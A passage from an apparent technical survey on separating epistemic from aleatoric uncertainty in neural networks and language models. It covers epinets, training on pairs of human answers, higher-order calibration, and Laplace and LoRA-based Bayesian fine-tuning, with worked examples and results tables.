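|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| ±2 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| ±5 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

Joint log-loss on held-out data can help to choose between these scales, but only for inputs like those in the held-out data.

Osband and colleagues found that a smaller scale improved single-label predictions on the Neural Testbed, but joint predictions got worse when the scale was too small or too large. On ImageNet, a scale of 1 worked well, and performance fell quickly at much larger scales. The Neural Testbed results were also sensitive to the weight penalty, which limits how strongly the learnable part can cancel the prior.

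For the Neural Testbed, "Epistemic Neural Networks" roughly adjusts the scale and the penalty to suit each problem's amount of training data and noise level. This is reasonable in a synthetic test, where the noise level is known, but on real data the noise level is part of what a user wants to learn from the epinet.

The prior network's design matters as well as its scale. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) uses epinets to choose batches of molecules to test, and notes that the prior's architecture and starting weights can critically affect the correlations between predictions. Those correlations determine whether testing one molecule would make testing another redundant, so a poor prior could lead to a wasteful batch even if each individual prediction were accurate.

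### Choosing what a language model learns from

An epinet needs only a network's features, so it can also be added to a language model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022) added one to BERT, a language model with about 100 million parameters. They used it to choose training examples for the classification tasks in GLUE, a standard set of language tests. In one of these tasks, MNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

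At each step, the researchers ranked 40 unlabelled examples by priority and trained the model on the top four. They compared priorities based on total uncertainty, such as the entropy of the average prediction, with two based on how much the prediction varied with $z$, namely the variance of the predicted probabilities and mutual information.

The epinet matched BERT's usual performance on the full dataset with about half as many labels, averaged across tasks, when it used either of the epistemic priorities. The two priorities performed almost identically. On MNLI, models that used total uncertainty stopped improving earlier and never reached the usual performance. The researchers attribute this to choosing noisy examples. An epinet trained on random examples also did much worse, so the benefit didn't come from the extra network alone.

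The epinet's label savings on BERT are better evidence than its ImageNet scores that it usefully separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because choosing examples for their randomness wastes labels. Ensembles and dropout also saved many labels on BERT, though they used more computation, so the result doesn't show that only an epinet can separate the two.

Researchers have since used epistemic neural networks to decide which human feedback to collect. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on the features of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. For each prompt, the language model wrote 100 candidate responses, and the system chose two for a simulated rater to compare. A 50/50 prediction from the reward model should vary much with $z$ only if the model has been trained on too little feedback.

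The best method drew two values of $z$ and, for each, took the response with the highest reward. It needed far fewer comparisons than choosing pairs at random, and fewer than the best method without an uncertainty estimate. Choosing the pair with the most epistemic uncertainty worked less well. Dwaracherla and colleagues explain that this can waste comparisons on responses already known to be poor. A selection method therefore has to account for which information would be useful, even when its uncertainty estimate is correct.

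Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, applied the idea to a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their system matched standard training on 200,000. They project, by extrapolation, a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons. The system also updated the language model continuously and used a modified training rule, so the tenfold saving isn't due to uncertainty estimates alone. It represented uncertainty with an ensemble of small output networks on one shared language model. Such an ensemble avoids most of the computation needed to train and run many full models, which was the main argument for epinets.

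Most of these results come from overlapping teams at Google DeepMind, but other projects have adopted the epinet. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) uses one to select training examples in languages with little labelled text. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to represent uncertainty about the value of actions when a system learns only from a fixed set of past experience.

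The randomness in the two feedback experiments was also unusually easy to model, because the simulated rater chose between responses with probabilities given by the same standard formula that the reward models assumed. Real raters may disagree because they want different things, and a reward model that assumes one shared scale of quality could wrongly model that disagreement as noise.

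## What can be learned from two or more human answers to the same question?

Epinets and ensembles usually train on one answer per question, so they rely partly on assumptions, such as the design of a prior network, to tell randomness from ignorance. A second, independent answer to the same question provides direct evidence for this distinction. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) showed how to train a network on pairs of answers so that it can estimate its ignorance about questions that nobody has answered yet.

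### Training on pairs

Each training example has a question $x$ and two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, from people who answered independently. The network predicts the first answer from the question alone, then predicts the second from the question and the first answer. The loss is ordinary log-loss on both:

$$-\log p_1(y_1 \mid x) - \log p_2(y_2 \mid y_1, x).$$

If the network already predicts the true answer distribution, seeing $y_1$ can't improve its prediction of $y_2$. If it lacks information about the question, $y_1$ provides some. Johnson and colleagues call this use of the first answer "cheating", by analogy with a student who gains from copying only if they don't know the answer. Training discourages always copying $y_1$, because a network that did so would do badly on questions where people's answers differ.

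After training, the network can measure its ignorance without any human answers. It scores a possible answer $y$ once as the first answer, and again as the second answer with $y$ already in first place. The two scores give an *epistemic variance* and an *epistemic confidence*:

$$V(y \mid x) = p_1(y \mid x)\,\big[p_2(y \mid y,x) - p_1(y \mid x)\big], \qquad C(y \mid x) = \frac{p_1(y \mid x)}{p_2(y \mid y,x)}.$$

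Here are the results for an answer with an initial probability of 0.5:

| Probability after seeing the same answer | Epistemic variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The top row fits a fair coin and the bottom row a trick coin. The total variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ in every row, so a rise to 0.9 means 80% of the uncertainty is epistemic. The row with 0.82 matches the ensemble whose two members predict 0.9 and 0.1. The ensemble's variance of 0.16 comes from disagreement between its networks, whereas a network trained on pairs learns the same variance from how often people agree.

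### Second-order calibration

Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of a certain answer to input $x$. A calibrated network predicts the average, $\mathbb{E}[p]$, over the group of inputs for which it gives the same output. *Second-order calibration* also requires it to predict correctly how much $p(x)$ varies within the group. With more than two possible answers, it must also predict how their probabilities vary together.

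Johnson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs. Two people who answer independently both give the answer with probability $p(x)^2$, which averages $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$ over the group. A network calibrated on pairs therefore has $p_2(y \mid y,x) = \mathbb{E}[p^2]/\mathbb{E}[p]$, and the variance formula becomes

$$V = \mathbb{E}[p]\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} - \mathbb{E}[p]\right) = \mathbb{E}[p^2] - \mathbb{E}[p]^2 = \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

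Conversely, the averages and covariances of the true probabilities determine the predicted table of pairs. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* extends the result to numerical answers, where the covariance between the two predicted numbers equals the variance of the true averages within the group.

The similar term "epistemic calibration" can cause confusion. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) defines it as having the right average among inputs that get the same predicted spread, which a model can do even if the spread itself is wrong.

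Pairs of answers can also correct a badly calibrated model. If the model gives "yes" a probability of $q$, the true probability is $p$, and the labels are 0 or 1, the average of $(y_1-q)(y_2-q)$ is exactly $(p-q)^2$. With $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the product is 0.25 when the labels match and −0.25 when they differ. They match 82% of the time, so the average is 0.16, or $0.4^2$. With one label, the average of $(y_1-q)^2$ would be 0.25, because it also includes the randomness of the label.

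Johnson and colleagues use this identity to build confidence intervals for the true probability without assumptions about how the data arose. They explain that *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* proves that when each input appears only once, any such interval must usually contain 0 or 1, so it can't confirm that an outcome is close to 50/50. A second label removes that limit, but the intervals are still wide. To guarantee that 95% of true probabilities lie within 0.1 of a prediction of 0.5, even a calibrated model needs a variance of at most 0.0005. With that variance, seeing an answer once could raise the model's probability of the same answer only from 0.5 to 0.501.

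### Answers that a human would never give

For an imitator, the worst answers are those with a true probability of zero. Johnson and colleagues call these *statistical hallucinations*, which include false statements and actions the demonstrator would never take. If the network is calibrated on pairs, the probability that an answer is a statistical hallucination is at most $1-C$.

The bound follows from the same averages over the group, since $C = \mathbb{E}[p]^2/\mathbb{E}[p^2]$. If the answer is possible for a fraction $s$ of the inputs, then $\mathbb{E}[p]^2 \le s\,\mathbb{E}[p^2]$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So $C$ is at most $s$, and the fraction of inputs for which the answer is impossible is at most $1-C$.

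This distinguishes the restaurant question from the birth-date question, which semantic entropy could not do. Suppose a model gives each of ten answers a probability of 0.1. For the restaurants, where people's answers vary, seeing one answer doesn't change the probabilities, so the confidence is 1. For the birth dates, seeing one date should raise its probability to 1, so the confidence is 0.1. The bound then allows a 90% chance that the date is false, which is exactly right if all ten dates are equally plausible.

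A system that answers only when its confidence is at least 0.95 would therefore give impossible answers at most 5% of the time. A querying imitator could ask whenever its confidence is below that threshold.

### Fifty people label the same photograph

CIFAR-10H is a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, each with labels from at least 50 people, so researchers know the true answer distributions fairly precisely. Johnson and colleagues pretrained their networks on a larger set with three labels per photograph, then used half of CIFAR-10H for further training and validation and half for testing. Every method received two random labels at a time, but only the pair models predicted them jointly.

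They also made the task harder in two ways. In one version, they split each class into three subclasses and assigned these at random in fixed proportions, which adds only aleatoric uncertainty. In the other, they rearranged the pixels in the middle of every photograph in the same way. This loses no information but makes the photographs harder to learn from, so any extra uncertainty is epistemic.

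Each cell below gives a method's estimate of its own error, followed by its actual error. The error is the squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, summed over the classes.

| Method | Original | Extra classes | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, all uncertainty counted as epistemic | 0.142 / 0.065 | 0.574 / 0.034 | 0.354 / 0.314 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 / 0.053 | 0.007 / 0.027 | 0.028 / 0.289 |
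| Evidential network (predicts a distribution over distributions) | 0.053 / 0.430 | 0.031 / 0.417 | 0.068 / 0.629 |
| SNGP (approximates a Gaussian process) | 0.005 / 0.052 | 0.030 / 0.026 | 0.014 / 0.285 |
| Epinet | 0.015 / 0.071 | 0.083 / 0.041 | 0.044 / 0.314 |
| Pair model, plain network | 0.052 / 0.068 | 0.029 / 0.037 | 0.252 / 0.303 |
| Pair model, SNGP network | 0.054 / 0.052 | 0.032 / 0.028 | 0.280 / 0.286 |

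On the original photographs, the ensemble's actual error was almost four times its prediction, and the epinet's was nearly five times. The better pair model predicted an error of 0.054, and its actual error was 0.052. Johnson and colleagues also sorted predictions into 100 bins by predicted error and compared predicted with actual error in each bin. The typical gap was 0.009 for this model, 0.039 for the ensemble and 0.056 for the epinet.

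One of the two harder versions made the labels more random, and the other made the photographs harder to learn from. The epinet's predicted error rose more in the first version, although its actual error fell there and more than quadrupled in the second. The better pair model followed both changes closely.

The comparison is limited because the results for the two harder versions come from one training run each. Johnson and colleagues also took the epinet's settings from a published model and chose not to tune any method for second-order calibration. A different prior scale might have helped the epinet, but choosing the right scale would have required repeated labels. The pair models sometimes overfitted and gave negative variances, so training included a penalty to discourage this.

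### Statements about the digits of π

To test free text, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training answers were true statements about the digit, chosen at random, which might name it, spell it, or describe it as odd or even. Early digits came up more often than later ones, so the model learned only some of the digits.

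The model had learned that digit 236 is an eight, but it had not learned digit 2506:

| Digit | Statement | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 236 | "Sure, it's spelled with 5 letters" | 0.8% | 0.96 |
| 2506 | "That's an even number" | 2.5% | 0.53 |
| 2506 | "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.2% | 0.09 |

The true statement about digit 236 has a lower probability than the guess that digit 2506 is even, because there are many ways to say something true about a known digit. Confidence corrects for this by comparing a sentence with itself. For digit 2506, the confidences are close to the 0.5 and 0.1 expected if all ten digits were equally likely.

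Johnson and colleagues sampled 120 statements for each of the first 3,000 digits. False statements were generally slightly less common than the bound allows. Filtering by confidence let the model answer more often, with fewer false statements, than filtering by probability or by how many sampled answers had the same meaning.

However, some confidences were above 1, which can't happen in a calibrated model. Values slightly above 1 usually belonged to true statements, but a few reached 10,000 or more, and most of those statements were false. For digit 236, the model once wrote that the number is spelled with eight letters. This was an unlikely slip, and the model gave the sentence a probability about 15,000 times lower when scoring it again as a second answer. Selecting statements by high confidence would rank such a slip above any true statement. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend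 rejecting answers whose confidence is far from 1 in either direction.

### A lake with a hidden hazard

In the Frozen Lake task, a model imitates experts who walk across a grid to a goal. The best path usually crosses a lake, but one of the lake's nine squares is unsafe, and which one varies by episode. The experts always know which square to avoid, but the model's input shows it only half the time. In each training pair, both experts faced the same unsafe square.

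A plain imitator that can't see the unsafe square would copy the experts' mixture of paths and sometimes walk onto it. Johnson and colleagues made the model reject any path whose confidence differed from 1 by more than 0.05. When the model could see the unsafe square, it behaved much like the experts, though it occasionally rejected safe paths. When it couldn't see the square, it rejected paths across the lake and went around it.

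An ensemble would probably miss this hazard, because with enough demonstrations all its members would learn the same mixture of paths and agree. The test was a proof of concept, and the paper shows sample paths instead of accident rates.

### More than two answers

Ahdritz and colleagues generalise the method to $k$ independent answers per input. Their predictor outputs a weighted mixture of possible answer distributions, much as an ensemble does. The predictor is *higher-order calibrated* if the true answer distributions occur in those proportions among the inputs that get the same mixture. For X-rays, an equal mixture of a 0% and a 100% chance of needing a cast is correct if half the scans in the group clearly need one and the other half clearly don't.

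Higher-order calibration makes the usual entropy split correct on average. The aleatoric part equals the average entropy of the true answer distributions in the group, and the epistemic part equals their average KL divergence from the group's mean.

With yes-or-no answers, two per input are enough to split variance, because $p(1-p)$ is half the rate at which two answers differ. They are not enough to split entropy, as these two groups of inputs show:

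| True probabilities of "yes" in the group | Two answers match | Three match | Four match | Average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for half the inputs, 0.1 for the other half | 82% | 73% | 65.6% | 0.325 |
| 0.5 for 36% of inputs, 0 for 32%, 1 for 32% | 82% | 73% | 68.5% | 0.250 |

Both groups have an average prediction of 0.5, and even three answers per input can't distinguish them.

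Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a predictor calibrated on $k$ answers is close to higher-order calibrated. With $\ell$ possible answers, the extra error is at most $\ell/(2\sqrt{k})$, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. Lowering this bound to 0.1 takes 100 answers per input for yes-or-no questions and 2,500 for questions with ten options.

The number of inputs needed can also grow quickly with the number of options and the number of answers per input. One of their methods groups inputs by an ordinary network's prediction, then records which combinations of answers occur in each group. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% certainty, their formula requires about 2,100 inputs per group for yes-or-no questions with ten answers each. For questions with ten options, it requires about 8,200 inputs per group with two answers each and 12.8 million with ten answers each.

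Far less data can be useful in practice. Ahdritz and colleagues tested this method on FER+, a set of about 36,000 face photographs, each with emotion labels from ten people. They compared the method with training a network directly on several labels at once, and measured the error in the estimated aleatoric entropy, whose true average was about 0.6 nats.

| Labels per face | Error, sorting into groups | Error, direct training |
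|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.349 | 0.418 |
| 3 | 0.217 | 0.369 |
| 4 | 0.139 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 0.041 | not reported |

Part of the improvement comes from measuring entropy on larger samples. Two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, and a matching pair has zero entropy, so pairs give an average entropy of 0.347 nats instead of the true 0.693. The result for ten labels is also somewhat too favorable, because the test treats each face's ten labels as its true answer distribution.

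On CIFAR-10H, the error fell from 0.501 with one label to 0.307 with two and 0.026 with fifty. An ensemble had an error of 0.308 and an epinet 0.307. These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper gives the average entropy of the labels as 0.17 nats. A method that always estimated zero entropy should then have an error of 0.17, lower than both the ensemble and the epinet.

### Correcting an existing model

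Repeated answers can also correct the uncertainty estimates of a model trained without them. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, do this for yes-or-no predictions. Suppose an ensemble reports a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01 for many inputs, each with two labels. If 50% of the individual labels are "yes" and both labels are "yes" for 41% of the inputs, the correct variance is $0.41 - 0.5^2 = 0.16$. Their method learns such corrections as a smooth function of the reported mean and variance.

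Ciosek and colleagues prove that, with $n$ pairs, the remaining calibration error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof requires adding a little random noise to the model's reported values. Without some smoothing, the error in measuring calibration might not shrink at all in the worst case.

Simple corrections can work well with ordinary predictions too. On labels for the severity of cyberbullying, *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) compared training on the annotators' full label distributions with a 12-parameter correction. The average distance to the annotators' distribution was 0.228 with training and 0.233 with the correction. The correction improves the predicted label distribution, but it doesn't estimate how far that distribution might be from the truth.

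### Which two answers make a pair?

The choice of pairs determines which uncertainty counts as epistemic. Both demonstrations in a Frozen Lake pair had the same unsafe square, so the model's uncertainty about its location counted as epistemic. If the square had moved between the two demonstrations, that uncertainty would have counted as aleatoric.

How the pairs are drawn also matters when people disagree. Suppose half of all annotators always call a certain comment rude and the other half never do. If each pair comes from two random annotators, one label doesn't help to predict the other, and the confidence is 1. This is correct for a model that imitates the population. If both labels come from the same annotator, seeing the first raises the probability that the second will match it from 0.5 to 1, and the confidence is 0.5. A model of one particular annotator should use the second kind of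 pair, because it is still uncertain which group that annotator belongs to.

A model trained on strangers' answers to imitate one person can therefore make the dangerous mistake of acting at random where that person would always do the same thing. Choosing strangers with a similar background may not solve this. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier work showing that differences between individual annotators aren't fully explained by differences between demographic groups.

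Asking the same person twice creates a different problem, because people remember their answers. Suppose someone would choose between two options at random, but 20% of the time repeats their first answer. The probability that the two answers match then rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the confidence drops to 0.83 although there is nothing left to learn. If they always repeat their first answer, all the uncertainty looks epistemic. The imitator would then ask too often. Waiting longer between questions would reduce the effect of memory, but the person's preferences might change in the meantime.

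None of these experiments imitates one real person. The Frozen Lake experiment comes closest, because its simulated expert can repeat an episode without remembering the previous attempt.

*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) instead uses disagreement between annotators to build a set of plausible label distributions for each input, and treats the ambiguity about which one is right as epistemic. That makes sense if the annotators are unreliable judges of one correct distribution. For Johnson and colleagues, the model has to predict the annotators' choices, so real variation among those choices is aleatoric.

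### Rare exceptions and situations that never repeat

The guarantees hold on average over inputs that the model treats alike, so they can hide rare exceptions. Suppose a model can't tell 1,000 situations apart. In 990 of them, the demonstrator takes a certain action half the time, and in the other ten, never. The model gives the action a probability of 0.495, which rises to 0.5 after it sees the action once, so the confidence is 0.99. The bound correctly allows a 1% chance that the action is one the demonstrator would never take. But an imitator with a threshold of 0.95 would act on its own in all 1,000 situations, and in the ten exceptions it would take the action almost half the time. An imitator using the minimum rule of Cohen and colleagues would ask the demonstrator in those ten situations if at least one of the models it kept gave the action a probability near zero.

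The guarantees also assume that new inputs resemble those used for calibration. An agent whose actions lead it into unusual situations may break this assumption.

Many situations also happen only once. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a patient's health outcome. Inputs can repeat by chance when there are few distinct ones. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) proves that narrow intervals around true averages are possible once the number of examples reaches about the square root of the effective number of distinct inputs. For a million equally common inputs, that is about 1,000 examples, roughly when the first repeats appear. But long conversations and camera images almost never repeat exactly.

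Researchers can sometimes repeat a question without repeating the event. For example, two operators can watch the same recording from a robot and each choose the robot's next action. Ahdritz and colleagues also suggest training a small model to imitate a large one, because the large model can generate many answers to the same question. The small model would then learn to estimate its epistemic uncertainty about the large model's answers, which may be wrong.

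### Use with language models

Johnson and colleagues expected their method to scale to large models and suggested collecting pairs of answers for fine-tuning. Published attempts to fine-tune a large language model this way are hard to find, even in 2025 and 2026. The π model had only 19 million parameters and learned from a small artificial grammar, so its results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on open-ended questions.

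Suitable data exists for some narrower tasks. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* describes the GoEmotions dataset, which keeps each annotator's labels for 58,000 Reddit comments across 28 emotion categories. A language model could supply the second answer more cheaply than another person, but *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes that labels from language models only partly reproduce the pattern of human disagreement.

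Learning how much people disagree is also not enough to improve a model's epistemic estimates. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) compared a text classifier trained with and without labels for annotator disagreement. The labels raised the correlation score for its aleatoric estimates from 0.523 to 0.785, while the score for its epistemic estimates stayed at about 0.28. The classifier estimates the two kinds of uncertainty separately, so better information about one doesn't improve the other, whereas a pair model derives both estimates from the same joint prediction.

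*Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) notes that training on human preferences tends to make models overconfident, so this training could also spoil the calibration that the bounds require. Developers would therefore need to check calibration on pairs after all other training, using fresh questions with two human answers each.

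## Do approximate posteriors over weights capture a network's ignorance?

Most training data has only one answer per question. A posterior over the network's weights can still express ignorance, because weight settings that fit the training data equally well may disagree about a new input. Approximating this posterior around a single trained network can take little compute, and researchers have applied such approximations to fine-tuned language models since 2023.

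### The Laplace approximation

The *Laplace approximation* fits a Gaussian around the weights that ordinary training finds. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) argues that it deserves wider use because anyone can add it to a trained network, even a downloaded one.

Training minimises a loss $L(\theta)$, which is the total log-loss on the training data plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ on large weights. The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance $1/\lambda$ for each weight, so the posterior is proportional to $e^{-L(\theta)}$. At the optimum $\theta^*$, the slope of the loss is zero, and nearby the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl:

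$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top (H+\lambda I)(\theta-\theta^*).$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the log-loss, which measure how sharply it curves in each direction. The exponential of minus this bowl is a Gaussian, so

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(\theta^*,\ (H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big).$$

The posterior variance is small in directions where moving the weights quickly worsens the fit, and stays at its prior value in directions where moving them doesn't affect the fit.

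In a model of a coin whose only weight is the log-odds of heads, each toss adds $p(1-p)$ to the curvature, or 0.25 when $p = 0.5$. With $\lambda = 1$, the variance after $n$ tosses, half of them heads, is $1/(0.25n+1)$. It is 1 before any tosses, 0.25 after 12 and 0.04 after 100. The model predicts 50/50 in all three cases, but the shrinking variance shows that the remaining uncertainty is increasingly aleatoric.

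### What the shortcuts lose

A network with 7 billion weights has a curvature matrix with about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, so every practical version takes shortcuts.

| Shortcut | What it does | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton | Combines the slope of the outputs in the weights with the curvature of the log-loss in the outputs | The curvature of the outputs in the weights |
| Kronecker factors | Describes each layer by two small matrices, one for its inputs and one for its gradients | Correlations between layers, and the link between inputs and gradients on individual examples |
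| Diagonal | Keeps one number per weight | All correlations between weights |
| Last layer only | Treats every other weight as certain | Uncertainty about the features |
| Linearised prediction | Replaces the network by a straight-line approximation around $\theta^*$ | The network's nonlinear response to larger changes in the weights |
| Probit formula | Adjusts each prediction by a formula instead of sampling | Correlations between the answers to different inputs |

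Kronecker factorization gives the best trade-off between storage and accuracy when approximating the curvature matrix. For a layer with 4096 inputs and 4096 outputs, the full matrix has about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries, and the two Kronecker factors together have 34 million. Daxberger and colleagues found that diagonal approximations performed significantly worse.

Linearising the network for prediction usually works better than sampling weights and running the original network, even though it adds another approximation. The linearised outputs for input $x$ have a Gaussian distribution with covariance $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$, where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights. The Gauss–Newton matrix is the exact curvature of the linearised network, so the posterior and the predictions belong to the same model.

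With two possible answers, the Gauss–Newton matrix also weights each training example by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one answer. This weight is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% and 0.001 for one of 99.9%. A network that has memorised its training labels predicts them with near certainty, so they add little curvature and the posterior stays wide. This helps to correct overconfidence, but the width partly reflects memorisation rather than a shortage of data.

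### Posteriors over adapters

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) makes these methods affordable for language models. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction,

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. A 4096 by 4096 layer has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns, so this *adapter* has $8\times(4096+4096) = 65{,}536$ weights, or 0.4% as many. As *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, $B$ usually starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins from the pretrained model.

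Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) applied the Laplace approximation to adapters in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, a method they called Laplace-LoRA. Their adapters for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 had about 6 million weights in total. A full curvature matrix for the adapters would still have 36 trillion entries, so they used Kronecker factors. One factor per adapter matrix would have been as large as the frozen layer, so they compressed it to a low rank.

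*BLoB* (2024) learns the posterior during fine-tuning instead. It gives each entry of $A$ a mean and a standard deviation, and samples $A$ at every training step. The loss is the usual log-loss plus a KL penalty for moving away from the prior, which stops the standard deviations from shrinking to zero. Each entry of $B$ has a single learned value, so with a rank of 8 the random changes to a layer's output always lie in the span of $B$'s eight columns.

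*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) avoids the extra training by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of a trained adapter. It searches for the largest noise scale that keeps performance within a chosen tolerance. That scale measures how much the weights can change before performance drops too far, which may not match how much uncertainty about the weights remains after seeing the data.

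Later methods mostly shrink the random part or make it more flexible. ScalaBL (2025) places a short random vector between $B$ and $A$, which needs only eight random numbers per layer at rank 8. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) randomly switches off whole ranks of the adapter, and *BaRA* (2026) varies the rank with the input. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on models with up to 30 billion weights. The method cut calibration error by up to 84% and log-loss by up to 76%, using about 1.2 times the training compute of an ordinary adapter.

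The simplest alternative is to train several adapters on one frozen model. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, did this with a 25-gigabyte LLaMA model and 30-megabyte adapters. The model and five adapters together need about 25.2 gigabytes of storage, compared with 125 for five full models. The ensembles were usually more accurate and better calibrated than single adapters.

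Because the members share pretrained weights, they differ only in their adapters' random starting points and the order of the training data, which could make them agree too much. However, *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) reports more diverse members than in ordinary ensembles on tasks such as image classification, so the effect may depend on the task and the training recipe.

### Better calibration without a better split

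Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on six sets of common-sense questions. Here are the results for two of them after 5,000 training steps. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (small) | Single adapter | 67.4% | 31.2 | 3.15 |
| | Three adapters | 68.0% | 24.7 | 2.46 |
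| | Laplace-LoRA | 67.3% | 2.1 | 0.60 |
| OpenBookQA | Single adapter | 78.7% | 16.1 | 0.99 |
| | Three adapters | 79.3% | 13.3 | 0.87 |
| | Laplace-LoRA | 78.9% | 6.4 | 0.65 |

These improvements are large, but the baseline is very poor. Winogrande questions have two options, so assigning each a 50% probability gives a log-loss of 0.69, far better than the single adapter's 3.15. A model that was right 67.3% of the time and always reported 67.3% confidence would have a log-loss of 0.63 and no calibration error, yet its confidence would not show which questions it was ignorant about.

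Temperature scaling is a fairer comparison. It uses held-out data to set only the softmax temperature, so it contains no information about which inputs are unfamiliar. In a separate experiment with held-out data, it reduced the log-loss on Winogrande from 2.75 to 0.68, and Laplace-LoRA reached 0.66. Across the six tasks, Laplace-LoRA's advantage over temperature scaling was between 0.01 and 0.05 nats. Nearly all of the gain came from lowering confidence on all inputs. Laplace-LoRA can be tuned without held-out data, though, which is a practical advantage.

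None of the usual scores would reveal a wrong split anyway:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the top answer is right |
| Calibration error | Total uncertainty, averaged over predictions with similar confidence |
| Log-loss on single answers | Total uncertainty, input by input |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Total uncertainty if the detector uses confidence or entropy, and the epistemic part if it uses disagreement or mutual information |

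Two adapters that predict 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two that both predict 0.5, so the top three measures can't distinguish the two pairs. Detection with mutual information does account for how much the adapters disagree, but it checks only whether unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones, so the amount of uncertainty labelled epistemic could still be badly wrong.

An approximate posterior can lower a network's confidence on unfamiliar images without making confidence much better at distinguishing them from familiar ones. Daxberger and colleagues showed unfamiliar images to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The network's average confidence on these images was 76%, and a robust version of the Laplace approximation reduced it to 56%. But the probability that an unfamiliar image got less confidence than a familiar one barely changed, from 92.1% to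 92.4%. An ordinary ensemble reached 94.0%.

After fine-tuning the model on OpenBookQA, Yang and colleagues also tested it on four-option exam questions from other subjects. Laplace-LoRA reduced the log-loss on law questions from 2.12 to 1.74, but assigning each option a probability of 25% would have scored 1.39. It also did worse than this uniform prediction on engineering and health, although its accuracy was well above chance. Its total uncertainty was still too low on the subjects where it most needed to be high.

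### A newer comparison

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared most of these methods on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was very competitive with the more complex methods at every model size. On Winogrande, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores when there was little training data, but the scores of all methods converged as the training set grew. The benefit of capturing epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data in this way, but any technique that limits overfitting could produce the same pattern.

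They also added noise to medical scans. With heavy noise, the Bayesian methods were much more uncertain about their wrong answers than a single adapter was, and temperature scaling again did well. The experiment can't test whether the methods separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because a badly damaged scan may no longer contain the answer. Even a perfect model would then be uncertain, and that uncertainty would be aleatoric.

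Their most promising result came from active learning. A model had to match a graph to its formula, starting with ten labelled examples and choosing ten more in each round. The Bayesian methods chose examples by mutual information, and the others by entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a lower log-loss than the non-Bayesian ones.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Each graph has one correct formula, so the experiment could not test whether choosing examples by mutual information avoids random labels. The methods also differed in both how they trained and which examples they chose. Samplawski and colleagues suggest that ScalaBL performed best because its small random subspace limits overfitting. Training every method on the same chosen examples would separate the effect of training from the effect of example choice.

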